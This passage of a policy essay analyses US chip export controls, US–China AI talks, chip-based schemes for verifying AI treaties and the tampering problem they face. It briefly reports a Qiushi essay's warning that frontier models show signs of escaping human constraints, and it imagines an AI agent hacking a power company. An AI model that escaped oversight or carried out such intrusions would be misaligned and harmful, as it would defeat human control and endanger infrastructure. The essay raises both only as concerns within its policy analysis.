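| May 2024 | First official AI talks, in Geneva | A week after Washington revoked some licences to supply Huawei |
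| July 2024 | China suspends talks on arms control | After American arms sales to Taiwan |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Two weeks before the December chip package |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to an official AI dialogue | Two weeks before guidance on Chinese-owned chip buyers |
| September 2026 | Agreement on a channel for AI incidents | At the summit that extended the trade truce |
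| November 2026 | Understanding on humans in military AI decisions | Three days after the remote-access rule |

Beijing cut off the climate talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It restored them five weeks after Washington imposed the most damaging technology controls China had yet faced. In July 2024, it again suspended talks because of Taiwan. Both times, Beijing gave up risk cooperation to punish American support for Taiwan, but it did not do the same in response to the chip controls.

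At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they took on no specific obligations. Researchers at Fudan University trace the official dialogue between Washington and Beijing to the San Francisco summit later that month. The Geneva talks that followed lasted a day and produced no joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained of American restrictions and suppression. The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was the two presidents' first agreement on AI in weapons, but it included no way to verify compliance.

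Unofficial talks have been steadier. The Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) at Tsinghua University has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The talks began in October 2019, five months after the US added Huawei to its Entity List, and continued through every round of chip controls. Scholars can meet when officials won't, but they cannot make commitments for their governments.

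### Three summits in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May produced an agreement to hold official talks on AI. *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) did not mention the agreement, although it covered topics from agriculture to ping-pong. A spokesperson confirmed it four days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Nothing had been signed by mid-September, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

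Before the September summit, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". They set up a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents, though the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

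An undefined channel could still be useful. If an AI agent running on American servers broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered it. They could ask through the channel, but they would have to decide whether to believe the answer.

The November understanding is less clear because the two governments describe it differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control,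 but there is no mention of military decisions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

AI is also missing from the written declaration that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeat Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, as Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty two years after their statement, so a vague sentence from two leaders is sometimes a first step toward a treaty.

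In June, Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). Nothing agreed since comes close to one. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

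### How Chinese writers link the controls to the talks

The most authoritative Chinese statement on this appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) warns, in terms AI safety researchers would recognise, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 adds that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, it could develop goals that people never intended and even threaten human survival.

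The essay also blames unnamed countries for repeatedly issuing unilateral export controls. It argues that these controls keep eroding trust between the great powers and have made it hard to advance work on controlling military AI, sharing open-source technology and assessing risks jointly. The essay appeared on the morning that Washington issued its remote-access rule, so the complaint is about earlier controls. Eleven days after the rule was issued, the journal's website reissued the text in shorter pieces. It left unchanged both the passage on export controls, in Qiushi's *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* (2026), and the warning about human survival, in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

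Party members are among the journal's main readers, which makes the essay better evidence than a speech to foreigners. It is still a public document, and blaming Washington for stalled cooperation is useful to Beijing whether or not it is true. The essay also names three other weaknesses in international AI governance that would exist without chip controls: negotiations take years, too many bodies work in parallel, and governments interpret shared principles differently.

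Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, namely climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday public services, so that successful projects can build trust. That may be realistic, but none of these projects would do much about AI models that escape human control. If that danger is as serious as the essay says, this is a slow way to address it.

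Other Chinese statements are warmer. Tian reports in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* that in June the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States. Wang Yi's explanation of "strategic stability" in May was more guarded, because it included respect for each other's right to development. Chinese officials often invoke that right when they object to technology controls, so Wang may have been leaving room to raise the chip dispute later, though he did not mention it.

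### Does denial poison trust?

Beijing has kept talking about AI after new technology controls, though it should have refused or agreed to less if denial damages trust. It signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after Washington widened the chip controls, and it met Trump three days after the remote-access rule. The two governments had no official AI dialogue before the controls began in October 2022. But ChatGPT came out the following month and made governments everywhere more interested in AI, so the timing doesn't show that the controls caused the talks.

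Washington says it is keeping the subjects apart. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". The signals from China are mixed. The scholar Zhao Minghao thinks Beijing is separating the chip dispute from the trade truce, but the commerce ministry linked the two by saying that the new chip rules violated the leaders' understandings, as The Straits Times reported. Separating the subjects makes it easier to keep talking, but it may also keep the talks shallow because it excludes the subjects each side cares about most.

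It is harder to tell whether chip controls have led Beijing to agree to less. The talks have produced little, and distrust over chips may be one reason, but Washington has not been asking for much more. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Without chip controls, Beijing would still face an American government that rejects international control of AI, and China would still have its own reasons to keep building it.

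The claim is more convincing for cooperation that requires sharing secrets. A joint assessment of a dangerous model would show a rival something about how the model works, so each side would need to believe that the other wanted to reduce the danger rather than learn how to catch up or tighten the next control. Chinese companies that have trained models on restricted chips have another reason to stay silent, because an honest account of the training might put them on the Entity List. Denial can therefore block risk cooperation directly, even if it does not anger Beijing.

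### Denial as leverage

Some supporters of controls argue that denial gets a rival to negotiate by giving the state that imposes it something to trade. The Cold War offers decent support for the general idea. Nixon argued that building missile defences would help persuade Moscow to limit its own, and the 1972 agreements limited both. In 1983 Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks over the deployment of new American missiles, and in 1987 Washington agreed to give up those missiles in return for the Soviet ones they had been deployed to counter. In both cases, Washington was willing to limit or give up weapons that Moscow feared.

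Chip controls can work this way only if Washington is willing to relax them in exchange for something specific. So far it has not named a safety commitment that would earn China more chips. Bessent's reason for keeping AI risk apart from competition suggests that Washington is unwilling to make such a trade. The Treasury secretary also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that sees its lead as a defence is unlikely to trade it away.

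Beijing has also made the chips less useful as a reward. When Washington approved Nvidia's H200 for sale, Chinese officials kept most of them out of the mainland. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes officials in Beijing as divided between those who want the computing power for China's AI companies and those who fear dependence. An offer of chips may appeal to the first group but would have to overcome opposition from the second.

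Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that the leverage from controls shrinks over time. Smugglers get chips through third countries, more efficient algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, and countries gain as much from using AI widely as from owning the best model. Washington's reversals also leave allies unsure what to plan for. Efficient algorithms also help developers who have more chips, but leverage that shrinks each year is still most useful if Washington uses it soon.

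Beijing seems to have joined the AI talks more out of fear of American models than because of the chip shortage. Shortly before the May summit, Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws. Lee says Chinese officials first treated it as hype or a pretext for restrictions, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyber tools and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. The Washington Examiner reported in July that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to cut off access to two newer models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

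This is also a kind of denial, but it resembles the missiles of the 1980s more than the machine tools. A country has an immediate reason to negotiate when its rival has a weapon-like capability, whereas being denied chips gives it a reason to make its own. In the DigiChina forum, Triolo suggests that Washington consider letting China benefit from defensive uses of such models to help secure critical infrastructure. Each side seems to prefer to believe that the other needed the talks. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators think Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race.

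### Chips that could verify an agreement

Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is computing, so several researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to check an AI agreement. Governments would agree that nobody may train a model with more than a certain number of operations unless it passes outside tests. Each advanced chip would go on a register when it left the factory. A circuit on the chip would count its operations, or shut it down when its licence expired. Inspectors would compare the counts with what developers had declared and look for signs of tampering.

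Versions of this idea appear in two 2025 papers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues) proposes a "pause button" for dangerous training runs, with each mechanism aimed at a chokepoint in the chip supply chain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher) goes further and calls for countries to build the means to halt frontier AI development together. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. Both plans work best when nearly all advanced chips come from a few companies that a few governments can regulate.

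Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms by how close engineers are to building them, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Space on the chip is a minor problem. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each across a chip, which would take up at most about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100. The main difficulty is stopping a government that physically possesses the chip from tampering with the blocks. Ansari thinks the realistic aim is to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible.

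The other problem is how long the counters would take. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use, so work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory makers, Huawei produces the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, before the counters would be widespread even on Nvidia's chips.

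Suppose a treaty limited each training run to 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a chip running at 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days would contribute about 3 × 10²¹. Crossing the limit would take about 32,000 unregistered H100s or their equivalent. Huawei's expected output for 2026 equals 880,000 H100s, so less than 4 per cent of it would be enough. A register that covered every Nvidia chip in the world but no Huawei chips would already have a serious gap.

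Denial caused only part of this gap, since China would probably have some domestic AI chips by now anyway. But the case against denial is strong here, because the controls and Beijing's response ended Nvidia's dominance in China, and so broke up the common supply, much sooner than the 2015 plans would have.

The controls have also made Chinese officials warier of the technology that could verify an AI treaty. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised locations. The technology for this is close to what a treaty would use, but to Chinese security officials, who were already questioning Nvidia about alleged flaws in the H20 in 2025, it looks like an American device inside a Chinese data centre. Governments would find it easier to get such features accepted in a treaty if they had not first proposed them for enforcing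 export controls.

Some kinds of verification need no shared supplier. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training from such records with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has tested it systematically against operators trying to hide training. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

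Inspectors could also count Chinese chips at the source, as Americans once counted missiles leaving the plant at Votkinsk. China's advanced chips come mainly from SMIC and a few other plants, so there would be few sites to monitor. But inspections there would require Beijing's consent, which Washington would not have needed to require counters in Nvidia's chips when nearly everyone bought from Nvidia.

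## Proposals for calibrated controls, tested against the evidence

Analysts and officials have proposed several ways for the United States to decide which chips and tools China may buy. These decisions affect China's army, its chip industry and the chances of an AI agreement that inspectors could verify. Most proposals concentrate on one of the four dials of calibration and neglect the others, most often assurance.

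### A small yard with a high fence

The Biden administration's slogan called for strict controls on a few technologies that matter to a military and come from few suppliers, while leaving other trade alone. Extreme ultraviolet lithography is the best evidence for this approach. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) credits American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 with helping to keep China from making advanced chips at scale. He is a former National Security Council official and was testifying to the Senate in favour of much broader controls. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a Georgetown University study of satellite controls, also found that denial works best where supply is geographically concentrated. Even there it only delays a determined rival, because cutting-edge technology eventually becomes ordinary.

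There is much less evidence that narrow controls avoid provocation. The 2007 rule was narrow, yet Chinese importers and their suppliers still responded by patenting more. Chinese factories, fearing further restrictions, have also replaced tools that the United States was still willing to sell. A narrow control can reassure a target only if the target expects it to stay narrow.

Jake Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead gave Chinese planners reason to doubt that the "small yard" of controlled technologies would stay small. *Export Controls*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, presents the small yard as a way to achieve that lead. Officials who only want to keep technology out of weapons can stop adding to the list at some point, but if they want the largest possible lead, almost anything that helps the rival catch up is a candidate.

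### Why narrow controls widen

Controls also widen because buyers and sellers find ways around them. Officials restricted the H20 after Nvidia had designed it to fit under the limits, and later extended the controls to rented chips and suspected smuggling routes, with each step making sense if the previous one did.

Congress may widen the controls again. Four bills gained support in November after a scandal linking Nvidia to a company that American officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three of them to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more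 than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales to China of chips in Nvidia's Blackwell class, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Joining the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | Joining the defence bill |
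| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking tools, after giving allies 150 days to match American rules | Joining the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department power to stop Chinese firms renting advanced chips abroad | Separate bill; the AI Overwatch Act now covers similar ground |

Closing a gap in an export control can widen the control, as in an earlier text of the AI Overwatch Act. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the text sets a high threshold, above which officials must refuse every licence, and a lower one, above which Congress can review sales. Officials would also have to refuse licences for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceeds only the lower threshold. Nvidia could then no longer design a chip to sit just under the ban, but China would also lose access to weaker chips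 than the ban was originally meant to cover.

Controls do not always widen. Officials cut the 2007 list by a third after companies commented on a draft, and CoCom's lists shrank when relations with Moscow improved. The remote-access rule, however, took effect three days after its release and before the comment period, so nobody outside government could help narrow it beforehand.

### What breadth cost American satellite makers

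The best-known warning about broad controls concerns satellites. In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from the State Department's arms export rules (ITAR) to the Commerce Department's looser ones. Around the same time, Chinese rockets carrying American satellites failed, and an insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would cover more launches. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) describes how the American satellite makers Loral and Hughes allegedly helped China find the faults without government approval. The violations mainly concerned the rockets, but members of Congress blamed the looser satellite rules. A 1998 law returned commercial satellites to ITAR on 15 March 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

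The law was meant to keep technology from China, but it slowed sales to other countries too. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that Arabsat, a long-standing Lockheed Martin customer, ordered two satellites from the European maker Astrium in 2003, mainly because it feared American paperwork would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada also turned to Astrium. The French company Alcatel offered an "ITAR-free" satellite, and its market share rose from around 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004.

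The most quoted figures, from Merton, show the American share of the commercial market falling from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005. Other counts show a smaller fall.

| Source | Before the 1999 change | After it | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merton | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) | About 50% |
| The Space Review | 83% (average) | 50% | Not given |
| Hoffner | 63% (1996–98) | 41% (2002–05) | 69% (2013) |

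The controls cannot explain all of this. The telecoms industry crashed in 2001, and two American satellite operators, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt. Makers record revenue when a satellite is launched, usually years after the order, so many of the satellites counted in the late 1990s had been ordered under the old ITAR regime. European governments were building up their own space industries anyway. Hoffner's strongest point is that the American share recovered to 69 per cent while the same controls were still in force.

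The Space Review estimates that ITAR cost American makers between $2.5 billion and $6 billion over about six years, or $0.4 billion to $1 billion a year. Applying the 48 per cent fall in Merton's figures to the industry's 2004 worldwide revenue of $10.2 billion gives a decline of $4.9 billion. The controls would then explain roughly a tenth to a fifth of the decline. The true share could be higher, since each lost order also helped a European competitor win the next one.

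The satellite makers lost customers because good alternatives were available in Europe, as Park's model would predict. Nvidia has no competitor that close, so buyers in Malaysia or Brazil who now need licences have fewer alternatives. But location tracking on every exported chip would give those buyers a reason to look for another supplier, and it would give Huawei a reason to try to win their business.

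### Selling older chips

Some people favour continuing to sell American chips to China. *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China*, published in January 2023 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that if China depends on American chips, Washington can cut them off when it really needs to. Cutting them off now, it argues, gives up that power and speeds up China's drive for independence. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, later defended sales of the H200 on similar grounds. Kooi's theory also favours selling freely to a rival in peacetime, provided the goods do no military harm before a conflict.

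That proviso is hard to meet. The January 2026 rule capped sales to China of the H200 and similar chips at half of each chip's American sales, which Khawam says would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. Chinese factories were expected to produce about half as many in 2026, so the sales could have tripled China's supply of new chips. A cap low enough to leave the Chinese military short of chips would probably also leave Chinese companies short, and they would keep ordering from Huawei.

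Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers had checks to keep the chips from the military. Critics at CNAS pointed out that buyers can redirect chips once the chips are in China, and that the Pentagon lists one of the most likely buyers, Tencent, as a Chinese military company. McGuire concluded that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that Washington should allow no sales.

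CEPA's *H200: A Perspective on Export Control Failures* describes decades of U.S. efforts to keep China two generations behind in processors. Chips improved so fast that the thresholds became obsolete, buyers used older chips in place of the best ones, and China invested more in its own industry. Even if a threshold rises every year, the target still depends on a foreign official's decision.

In the worked example, selling a degraded chip removes a state's reason to build its own only if the state puts little value on security. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s suggests that it values security highly. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". CNAS (2025) later published a commentary that contradicted its 2023 article, arguing that Xi had backed efforts to replace Nvidia long before the controls.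 Both can be true, because Xi may always have wanted to replace Nvidia while Chinese companies may have been slow to do it until Washington gave them a reason.

### Controlling the tools and selling the chips

A sender can try to preserve dependence by selling finished chips while denying the machines that make them. Few people defend this combination by name, but American policy came close to it in early 2026, when officials approved H200 sales and kept the controls on advanced tools. As Feith explains, chips give China computing power immediately, while tools let it produce its own later.

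Controls on manufacturing equipment have the better record. The lack of extreme ultraviolet machines holds SMIC at around 7 nanometres, and the "keystone equipment" identified in the Bucy Report was the part of the Soviet embargo most worth enforcing. Selling chips while restricting equipment would, in theory, take customers from Huawei and deprive it of the orders and complaints that help it improve.

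However, a state that can buy chips but is forbidden to learn to make them can see that the arrangement is meant to last. American officials said so in December 2024, when they listed impairing China's chip industry as an objective. Of all the designs, this one gives Beijing the clearest reason to build its own tools. It also delays China's shortage of computing power, so it is a poor choice for a sender who thinks the next few years will matter most.

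FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group, and Feith both therefore want to control chips and tools together.

### The case for strict denial

Advocates of strict denial start from the gap in chip production. Feith cites Institute for Progress estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. China has good engineers, plenty of electricity and a government willing to spend, so computing power is the one important input that Washington and its allies can still withhold. Chinese developers agree that they are short of it. In January a leading AI scientist at Alibaba gave China at most a 20 per cent chance of having the world's top AI company within five years, and blamed the lack of compute.

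They also think provocation does little harm, because Beijing would pursue self-reliance anyway. In Feith's view, loosening controls would subsidise China's effort. Chinese companies would use American chips to train better models, build stronger cloud services and sell Chinese AI systems to other countries, while the state kept funding Huawei. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that selling China the best chips was "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

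On this view, leaks are a reason to tighten enforcement. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of its total compute. If that is right, better enforcement could deny China more compute than most new rules would.

The argument that timing outweighs provocation goes further than Feith's, which is based on compute and does not forecast when advanced AI will arrive. The claim is that very capable AI will arrive before China can make enough chips of its own, and that the country ahead at that point will gain a lasting advantage. If so, factories that China finishes in the 2030s will come too late to matter, even if the controls provoked China into building every one of them.

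Suppose that without controls China would get 20 units of compute a year. Controls cut this to 10 for five years, but they also provoke extra investment, which gives China 25 a year from the sixth year on. China loses 50 units in the first five years and then gains 5 a year, so it breaks even at the end of year fifteen. A sender who expects the contest to be settled at the end of year four counts a 40-unit loss to China and none of the later gains from the provoked investment. Over twenty-five years, China has a net gain of 50 units.

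Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will still be far behind in 2028 but could grow quickly by 2030. This suggests that the timing argument is strong for anyone who expects decisive AI systems by about 2028, and weakens quickly for later dates.

Even if AI becomes decisive before China can catch up in chipmaking, this argument deals only with slow responses. New chip factories take years, but China announced its minerals ban one day after the December 2024 package. Beijing could also respond quickly by stealing a model's weights or by copying a model through training on its answers, which Feith says Chinese laboratories already do at scale. A government that believed it was about to lose permanently would also have more reason to take risks over Taiwan. The sooner advocates expect AI to be decisive, the more they need to worry about responses other than chipmaking.

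Beijing's refusal of most H200s suggests that it does not expect to lose so soon, which makes a desperate response seem somewhat less likely. If the advocates are right about AI, Chinese leaders would be making a serious mistake.

### Acting with allies

Nearly every proposal works better if other suppliers join, because Chinese factories have turned to European and Japanese tools when they could not buy American ones. Chatham House proposes adding limits on cloud services and access to trained models to the controls on hardware, so that anyone who evades one control still faces the others. It argues that these layered controls work only if allies share them.

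The MATCH Act would pressure allies to align their rules within 150 days. After that, as Feith describes it, Washington could if necessary use its authority over foreign goods that rely on American technology. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Negotiators have since softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so.

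The Soviet pipeline affair is a warning against coercing allies into an embargo, although the Dutch agreed to keep extreme ultraviolet machines from China. They had less to lose than the European governments that had jobs and gas at stake in the pipeline, because ASML had other buyers for its best machines. Dutch agreement would be harder to get for older machines, since China will provide about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue this year. The 150 days would also give Chinese factories time to stockpile, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023.

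Joint controls may give China more reason to build its own machines than American controls alone do, because they also cut off the foreign machines it could otherwise buy. Governments should therefore reserve joint controls for equipment that China would struggle to copy even with a strong reason to try.

### Relief in return for restraint

Controls could also be conditional, with the sender stating what conduct it objects to, what evidence would satisfy it and which controls it would lift in return. This is the only design built around assurance. It has some support from Clayton and colleagues' model, in which the dominant country gains by committing itself to restraint.

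The nearest example of conditional relief is the Busan truce, in which the United States and China each suspended some of their controls. Squire Patton Boggs notes that China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. Both sides have since renewed parts of the deal, so conditional relief can work between these two governments.

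But the two sides traded one control for another, and neither changed its conduct on AI or weapons. Such bargains also reward each side for creating new controls to give up. China's rare earth measures won it a concession within weeks, and Feith complains that Washington shelved the affiliates rule because Beijing threatened to retaliate.

A bargain over conduct would need a clearer purpose than American controls now have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) asks what end state the controls are meant to reach and how to measure success. Washington cannot tell Beijing what conduct would earn relief until it has answered those questions.

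### The assurance problem

A promise of relief also has to last as long as the investments it is meant to influence. Suppose a Chinese planner is choosing between continued imports and a chip factory that would take eight years to build and pay for itself. If there is a one in five chance each year that Washington will break its promise, the promise has a 17 per cent chance (0.8⁸) of lasting all eight years. If the yearly risk is one in twenty, the chance rises to 66 per cent.

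The recent record suggests odds worse than one in twenty. In nineteen months, Washington blocked the H20, allowed it again, opened sales of the H200 and restricted rented chips. A planner who saw this would sensibly treat the next permission as temporary.

Congress can also undo what a president promises. The January text of the AI Overwatch Act would have cancelled every existing licence for the chips it covered, including any granted under the rule issued that month, and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the American lead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 2. The bill's 30-day congressional review would matter less, because it follows the system for arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval without blocking any sales.

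Opposition in Congress makes relief look even less likely. At a hearing on 3 December, Scott said of advanced chips going to China, "That door must be locked. The key must be thrown away." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was just as hostile to the sales (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The satellite case suggests how long such a decision can last. The executive branch loosened the rules in 1996, Congress reversed the change two years later, and the satellites stayed under ITAR until 2014. Even then, the ban on selling them to China remained. Trump could suspend the affiliates rule to get rare earths moving again because it was only a regulation. If Congress writes chip and tool controls into law, a president may have much less to offer in the next crisis. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat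 to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China was already objecting in July, when lawmakers moved to put the three bills into the defence package.

A law could strengthen assurance if it set the terms for relief. For instance, Congress could specify that a control would lapse once inspectors had confirmed a limit on military AI, and a later president could not then withdraw the offer alone. The January text set conditions for the administration to meet, and nothing China did would have satisfied them. The bill would make American policy more predictable, but only in that Beijing could expect to be denied the technology.

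### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Breadth | Strictness | Timing and predictability | Assurance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small yard, high fence | Narrow, but tends to grow | High for listed items | Predictable only if the list stays short | Implied promise to leave other trade alone | Good that it delays at chokepoints; weak that it avoids provocation |
| Older chips on sale | Best chips only | Moderate | Thresholds need constant updating | Continued supply, which Washington can revoke | Weak; nobody has tried it with a firm promise |
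| Tools denied, chips sold | Tools only | High for tools | Slow to take effect | Chips stay available, but permanent dependence is the aim | Good for tool controls; weak for the combination |
| Strict denial | Chips, tools and remote access | Highest | Immediate; predictable if written into law | None | Good that it limits compute now; the timing claim is untested |
| Joint controls with allies | Same items, more suppliers | As strict as the loosest member | Slow to agree, which allows stockpiling | Relief may need several governments' consent | Good that going alone leaks; mixed on the cost to allies |
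| Relief for stated conduct | Any | Falls if the target complies | Must outlast changes of policy | Central to the design | Thin; the Busan truce traded controls, not conduct |
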